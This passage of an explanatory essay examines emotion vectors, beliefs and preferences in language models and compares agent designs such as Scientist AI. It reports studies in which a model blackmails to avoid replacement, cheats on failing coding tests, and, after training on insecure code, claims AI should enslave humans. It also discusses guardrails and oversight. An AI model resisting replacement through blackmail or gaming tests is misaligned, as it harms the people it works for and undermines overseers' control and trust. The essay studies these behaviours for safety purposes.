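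The evidence on motivation is better. Goldenberg and Gross describe a motivational shift as a change in the probability, speed and character of actions. Steering towards "desperate" alone raised the probability of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and on the list task it changed what the model looked for after a failure. But the researchers applied the steering throughout, so the model did not have to sustain the state itself.

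In another coding transcript, the model's activity for the concept "desperate" rose with each failed test and fell once a cheat succeeded, which resembles a short emotional episode. A better test would suppress that natural rise and measure whether the model's attention, reasoning length and final choice all changed together.

The neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends the functional definition in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*. She compares emotion with memory. A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores information for later use, although it does not experience remembering. Her comparison shows that a mental word can have a functional meaning. It does not address the objection from Goldenberg and Gross, who also define emotion by function but think its functions include more than Anthropic has shown.

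Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes an intermediate position and distinguishes three levels. At the first, a system has emotion concepts that affect its behaviour, and Zare thinks current language models have reached this level. At the second, the system also has internal variables that matter to its continued operation and directly change what it does. At the third, it also has a lasting history and a model of itself, which together could give it a stable character.

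Zare explains the second level by comparing a battery with a description of one. A model can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, or a later sentence can contradict it, but a robot cannot ignore an empty battery. One of Anthropic's examples falls between these cases. During a long coding session, Claude's "desperate" vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. The budget really limits what the model can do, but the model's reaction may still come from what it learned about people who run short of time.

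Zare's second level may be too easy to reach. Zare places simple robots there if they regulate their own needs, so the household robot might qualify just by having a battery rule that compares two numbers. A language model with 171 emotion concepts would then rank below the robot. The levels are more useful as a list of separate properties than as a scale of how emotional a system is.

### Reasoning ability under emotional steering

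If emotion and intellect were separable in operation, researchers could change a model's emotion vectors without changing how well it reasons. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They steered the model along three dimensions of emotion: valence, arousal (how intense the emotion is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). They then measured its performance on logic, programming and mathematics.

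To find what to change in the model's activity, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model the same task with different emotional labels and selected the features whose activity changed most. They then removed the labels and added those features to the model's activity at varying strengths.

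Accuracy tended to peak at moderate settings and fall at the extremes. Compared with neutral, the best valence setting raised success by 3.4% on average and the best arousal setting by 4.7%. Dominance raised it by up to 14.5%. Positive valence also increased the share of usable answers within the length limit by 33.1% compared with negative valence.

Steering with any strong signal might disrupt reasoning, so Sun and colleagues repeated the logic test with randomly chosen features. With these, accuracy varied by only 3.4% between the best and worst valence settings, compared with 34.1% for the emotional features. This difference is good evidence that the emotional features matter. But the test also makes the small gains less convincing, because the average improvement from the best valence setting was no larger than the variation from random features. The evidence of harm at extreme settings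 is clearer, though some of that harm may come from answers the model never finished.

The same study partly does what Goldenberg and Gross asked for. Sun and colleagues also steered an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and carrying out plans. With moderately raised arousal, the agent revised its plans 46% less often than in the neutral setting, while the way it carried out plans changed least. One emotional setting thus affected several stages of processing differently. As in the Anthropic experiments, though, the researchers held the setting in place from outside.

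Emotional wording in a prompt has a much weaker effect than internal steering. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varied by task, model and emotion. Choosing a suitable emotion for each question produced more reliable gains. A model can therefore process emotional language without much effect on its reasoning, even if strong internal steering would disrupt it.

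### When an internal state counts as a belief

Emotion is only one of the things researchers look for inside language models. They also look for beliefs, usually by training a *probe*, a simple readout that predicts from the model's activity whether it represents a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed four conditions for treating what a probe finds as a belief, which Zare summarises:

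- *Accuracy*: the readout is reliably correct on questions that the model should be expected to get right.
- *Coherence*: it gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and its answers fit together logically.
- *Uniformity*: the same readout works across different subjects.
- *Use*: changing the state changes the model's output in the way that changing a belief should.

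The conditions are a matter of degree, and meeting one is not enough. A probe trained only for accuracy might detect whether a statement sounds like an encyclopedia entry, if all the true statements in its training data do. A probe trained only for coherence might find another property that obeys the same logical rules. The grid-world model that Okcu and colleagues studied met the accuracy condition, but the evidence that it met the use condition was weak, because they could read whether it held the key much better than they could control its moves.

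Zare applies the four conditions to emotion vectors. Use has the best support, because steering with the vectors changes behaviour, although this does not show that they do everything emotions do. Coherence has partial support, since similar emotions have similar vectors. Uniformity across subjects remains unproven. Accuracy has no direct equivalent, because fear is not true or false. The nearest standard is whether fear is appropriate to the situation, and judging that requires a view of what is worth fearing, so we cannot tell from knowledge alone whether an emotion vector is active at the right time.

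### Consistent preferences

A model that has goals should at least choose consistently. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes. They fitted the choices with a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

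Here Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly, because no set of utilities produces that cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted better and had fewer cycles. They also found troubling preferences, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries more than the lives of people from others.

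Forced choices can exaggerate the strength of a model's preferences, since it has to pick one outcome even if it has none. Asking each question in both orders helps, because a model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent. But consistent answers to a questionnaire do not show that the model pursues those outcomes when it acts. The answers may also change during a conversation. Zare cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that the relative order of the values a model expresses becomes less stable as conversations grow longer.

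In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obeyed four axioms of rational choice, including independence and the rule against cyclic preferences, and how emotional steering affected their consistency. Models that wrote out their reasoning obeyed the axioms more often. Emotional steering made one such model, Qwen3-4B, modestly less consistent, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

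Fear also changed which gambles the model took. A 10% chance of $100, for example, is worth $10 on average, which is more than a certain $5. Without steering, the model nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. When a prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled. Adding a fear vector to its internal activity had a smaller effect, and the model still gambled more often as the gamble's average payoff rose.

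Tak and colleagues described the choices with a utility of *x*^ρ for winning *x* dollars and a separate weight for each probability. Fear lowered ρ and distorted the weights. In the example, if ρ fell from 1 to 0.5, the gamble would be worth 0.1 × √100 = 1 and the certain $5 would be worth about 2.2, so the model would refuse to gamble. But it would also refuse if ρ stayed at 1 and it treated the 10% chance as 4%, since 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is less than 5. The same ambiguity arose with the walker and his umbrella. Fear may affect the model's preferences, how it treats probabilities, or both, and the conclusion depends partly on the formulas chosen to describe its choices.

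### Training on insecure code

Training can also change a model's values by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

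Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code cannot alone explain the first copy's misalignment. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

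In a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found internal features that resembled characters, including a toxic one that strongly predicted this kind of misalignment. They could increase or reduce the misalignment by steering with that feature. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. In 2026, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced similar misalignment by training on wrong answers to harmless questions.

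These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to update only one part of a model by training it on examples. But they don't show that the model acquired a stable new goal. About four in five answers to the selected questions were still acceptable, and a model with a secret plan to harm people would have little reason to announce it. The evidence fits better with the model adopting a harmful character some of the time. Training can also be more selective. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences before and after its training as an assistant were highly correlated, except that its preference for harmful and unsafe tasks was weaker after training.

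### What steering can establish

Steering can show that a representation affects behaviour, especially if random changes of the same size do not have the same effect. This does not mean that two parts can be changed separately, because a measure such as the blackmail rate cannot show that one changed without the other.

Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a threat will prevent its replacement, assigns a value of 10 to staying in service, and subtracts 5 because blackmail is wrong. The threat is worth 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1, so the model does not make it. Steering could raise the threat's worth to 1 by increasing either the estimated chance to 60% or the value of staying to 15. The model would send the same blackmail email in both cases, although the first change is to a belief and the second is to a preference.

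Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the steered model how likely the threat is to work, and by testing it on the contents of the emails at the steering strength that produced a 72% blackmail rate. They should also check the answers against the model's internal activity, because steering might change its answers without changing the underlying representations.

Changing a fact while keeping emotion the same is harder, since emotion normally responds to facts. In the Tylenol example, a larger dose made the "terrified" vector more active. Researchers could hold that vector fixed while increasing the dose and see whether the model still recognised the overdose. If it did, its knowledge of the danger would not depend on the emotion concept, even though the emotion concept depends on that knowledge.

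## Agent designs that keep knowledge and goals apart

A designer can build an agent with separate parts for its beliefs and preferences, whereas researchers have to search for these in a trained language model. How separate they remain depends on what passes between the parts, since a goal can shape the agent's knowledge through any connection between them.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need *intentions* as well as beliefs and desires to act sensibly over time. Intentions commit them to a plan. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes intentions as the organising principle of agency in his theory. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the idea into a software design in the 1990s. A *belief–desire–intention agent* keeps its facts in one store, its goals in a second and its adopted plans in a third.

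According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), such theories explain how an agent's deliberation and commitments stay stable over time. Suppose the household robot finds the hall door shut and takes the nine-minute detour to its charger. Two minutes later, it learns that the door has opened. Going back to the kitchen and through the door would take 2 + 4 = 6 minutes, one minute less than finishing the detour. But a robot that reconsidered its plan after every new fact might lose more time than it saved, so the designer has to decide how readily it should reconsider.

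The robot's beliefs determine which plans it can use. A typical plan might be "to charge, if the hall door is open, drive through it". An engineer can replace the goal of charging with one of watering the plants without changing the beliefs. But the robot won't water anything unless it has a plan for doing so. Its beliefs may not include any facts about plants, because programmers tend to record only what the existing plans use. In this design, goals can therefore affect what the robot knows before it starts running.

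### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent in which most parts are learned. It stores most of its knowledge in a world model, and its basic goals are in a cost function that training cannot change.

| Part | What it does | In the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state | In the kitchen with a low battery |
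| World model | Predicts the results of actions | The detour leads to the hall |
| Intrinsic cost | Rates how bad a state is, by fixed rules | An empty battery costs 10 |
| Critic | Learns to predict later intrinsic costs | Waiting with a low battery usually ends badly |
| Actor | Looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Take the detour |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts to the task | Attend to doors, not dust |

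The actor proposes a series of actions and the world model predicts where they lead. The agent adds the intrinsic cost of the predicted states to the critic's estimate of later costs, and the actor revises the actions to lower the total. Suppose the robot can predict only three minutes ahead. Its battery will last that long whether it waits or starts the detour, so the intrinsic cost is 0 either way. But the critic estimates a later cost of 8 for waiting and 1 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. LeCun expects such agents to have the equivalent of emotions, produced by the intrinsic cost or by the critic's anticipation of it, so the critic's estimate of 8 for waiting would be something like fear.

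Because the intrinsic cost is fixed, learning cannot change what the agent ultimately tries to avoid. But the critic is a value function, so an engineer who changed the intrinsic cost would have to retrain the critic, along with any fast policy the actor had learned from its own plans. The current task also influences the world model through the configurator.

A fixed cost does not guarantee a fixed goal either. The cost rule detects an empty battery from the perception network's representation of it. If further training changed that representation, the same rule could start to penalise something else.

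By 2026, researchers had built parts of this design. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to predict what happens next in video, and a version trained further on robot data could plan a robot arm's movements. An engineer gave it a picture of the desired result, and it chose the movements whose predicted result was closest to the picture. Engineers could change the goal by changing the picture, without retraining the model. But V-JEPA 2 has no intrinsic cost or critic, so it does not test those parts of the proposal.

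LeCun has since left his post at Meta, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' introduction to an interview with him. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) says that agents of this general type still need a lot of data and engineering and are less widely used than language models with tools.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want the part of an AI system that holds knowledge to have no goals. They proposed a system called *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to build it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions available to a system. They aim for high intelligence while limiting the other two.

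The system has an *estimator*, which gives probabilities, and a *generator*, which proposes explanations for the estimator to weigh. Suppose a doctor asks how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. The generator might propose that the drug blocks an enzyme the liver needs. If the estimator gives this explanation a 30% chance, and puts the risk of damage at 50% if the explanation is true and 2% if it is false, the answer is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16%. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator evaluates them neutrally. The generator might still bias an answer by leaving out an explanation that the estimator would have rated highly.

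The estimator could pick up goals from human text, because people often write to persuade others or get what they want. LawZero therefore plans to attach a source to each claim in the training data. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth," even though the claim itself is false. The estimator learns that he wrote it and has to infer separately whether the claim is true. If the internet filled with web pages calling the Earth flat, the estimator would learn more about the people who wrote them without necessarily treating the claim as true.

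This works only if the estimator learns the difference between "X is true" and "people say X", even in subjects where the data contain few confirmed facts. Otherwise it might answer factual questions with popular opinion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats this as an assumption that still needs validation.

Goals could also come from training. A chatbot rewarded for approval, for example, may learn to flatter. LawZero wants Scientist AI's training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that training never favours an estimator because of the effects its answers would have. The rule also applies to choosing between versions, because keeping whichever version users liked best would select for approval.

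*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates a gap in the formal condition with forecasts that push a marker left or right along a line. An estimator that meets the condition has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot steer the marker towards a chosen point on the right. But it could still steer the marker to the centre, which is its own mirror image.

### The safety argument and its evidence

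A dangerous estimator could still arise by accident. The safety argument concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the steps of an attack to be harmless. Under its assumptions, it proves that at every stage of training

chance of a dangerous estimator ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous estimators at any level of accuracy before training, when their internal numbers are random. *C* is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million.

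The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that *R* is small because coordinated errors are a tiny fraction of all possible errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures *C* or *R*. Researchers could not estimate the share of dangerous estimators among accurate ones by sampling random networks, because random networks almost never predict well. Training could also accidentally favour dangerous estimators if they shared some feature that improves accuracy.

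Scientist AI keeps its goals in the *scaffold*, a program that surrounds the estimator. People specify a harm to avoid, and a guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of that harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose the estimator puts the chance of harm at 1% if the system withholds an answer and 3% if it gives one. The log-odds rise from ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 to ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.48, an increase of 1.12, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. An engineer can change the threshold without retraining the estimator.

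LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says its researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions. In an experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity at one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the experiment does not test Scientist AI.

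BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing power. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The case for Scientist AI is therefore still almost entirely theoretical.

### A language model inside a program

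A more common arrangement puts a language model inside an ordinary program. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a plumber. The program sends the model her request, a list of tools and notes from earlier conversations. The model writes a request for a web search, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the next prompt. When the model tries to pay a $250 deposit, the program blocks the payment because its code limits payments to $200. The model cannot take this limit into account unless the prompt includes it.

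*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this boundary between model and program the *Cartesian cut*, after Descartes' division of mind and body. In brains, by contrast, the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that move muscles and store memories.

The Cartesian cut separates learned prediction from engineered control, which is different from separating knowledge from goals. Both the model and the program hold knowledge, since the model has general knowledge and the program keeps the notes. The woman's request supplies one goal, the payment limit reflects another, and the model may have acquired preferences in training. An engineer who replaces only the request leaves the payment limit and any such preferences in place.

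This separation makes an agent easier to supervise, because engineers can record every message and restrict every tool. But all information must pass through text or a similar format, and small changes in that format can change the agent's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. A model may also seem weak because the program around it is poor, then perform suddenly better when someone fixes the program. The reasons a model writes down are also not always the ones that led to its choice.

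Control can also move from the program into the model. If engineers reward a model for successful series of tool calls, it may learn when to search, try again or stop, which the program used to control. The messages may look the same, but engineers can no longer find those rules in the code. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless developers resist it, and that it will make agents more capable but harder to oversee from outside.

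A more thorough division would use separate systems for an agent's goals, its understanding of the situation, its planning and its actions. People already divide work this way, as when a company hires consultants to study its situation and recommend a plan, then carries out the plan itself. With AI, the robot's owner could write down a goal while one system described the flat, another planned a route and a third drove the robot.

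The owner would need a planner with no hidden goals of its own. This seems possible in principle, since people can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. In practice, training a system to make good plans might also give it preferences about the results. Interchangeable parts may also work less well than parts that engineers develop together. For example, a map of the flat may be less useful to the robot if it was made without knowledge of the robot's task.

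### Objections to systems that only answer questions

Any scientist has to decide what to investigate, which seems to require goals. In the charger calculation, for example, whether the robot should look first depended on what was at stake. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that Scientist AI would not run experiments or seek new understanding beyond what it could work out from past data. People could choose the experiments and ask it what each would probably show. This keeps the choice of questions out of the estimator, but a system that chose its own experiments might learn faster.

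Designers still bring priorities to the estimator's training, because they decide which questions it practises on most. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires them to include enough questions about harm. Extra practice on a question need not bias the answer. If the evidence supports a 50% chance of harm and training counts every error on the question twice, the best answer is still 50%. But if training doubles the penalty only when harm occurs, the best answer under the usual logarithmic score rises to 67%. Fornasiere and colleagues regard such one-sided weighting as a preference.

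Another problem is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a system forecasts the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, savers stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but if training rewarded accuracy after the event, the 99% forecast would score better on average because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The system could learn to make banks fail without anyone intending it.

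LawZero's answer is to train the estimator on hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced 5% or 99%. What happens after a real announcement never affects that round of training. The scaffold then chooses which forecast to publish by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm. People still make a value judgement, but openly and outside the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. One difficulty is that records show only what happened after the published forecast.

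A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could use the predictor to estimate a robot's chance of reaching its charger by each route, then send the robot along the best one. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that a system that classifies chess moves by quality becomes an agent as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. For example, someone might ask it how to cure a disease and get a plan that includes building an agent.

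The objection holds for the complete system, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that people could use its predictor inside an agent. But the location of the goal still matters. In the route program, an engineer can find the goal in a line of code and replace it, and an honest predictor would have no stake in the change. The chess classifier is harder to redirect because a move's "quality" already means how much it helps to win.

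Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting public users to factual questions and excluding questions about how agents would behave, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Another copy of the system could filter out harmful requests. These restrictions would make misuse harder but would also exclude many useful questions in subjects such as economics and law, which are largely about what people do.

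Finally, users may prefer agents to tools because agents perform better. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky suggested building "tool AI", which would work like a map program that shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents can act without waiting for a person, and can learn better by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. Not having to wait could by itself save a lot of time. If a task has 50 steps and a person takes two minutes to approve each, approval adds 100 minutes.

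*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* agrees that competition between companies and between countries favours agents. It suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on rules if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents, because it could check their actions faster than a person could. This answers part of Branwen's objection, but the agents would still have goals, and the guardrail would have to recognise every dangerous action.

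### What a builder can do

If a builder can separate knowledge from goals with acceptable tradeoffs, they can keep the goal in a replaceable component. This suits a robot whose tasks change often. After changing the goal, the builder should retrain any critic or policy and check that the robot still draws the same conclusions from the same evidence.

If separation is impractical, the builder can train knowledge and goals together and test the result. The tests should include situations unlike those in training and check whether the agent recovers safely from mistakes and stops when told to. The builder should repeat the tests after every round of training, because even narrow training can change a model's values. Limits on payments and tools should stay in ordinary code, where training cannot remove them, although a capable model may still find ways around them.

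If the builder cannot test the agent's goals well enough to trust it, the remaining option is to restrict it to answering questions. The builder then has to prevent other programs from carrying out its answers automatically, and avoid choosing between versions by how much users like them. People also have to keep making the decisions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that they may come to rely on a system's advice so much that they lose control of what happens. A builder could check for this by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong recommendation and counting how many people accept it.
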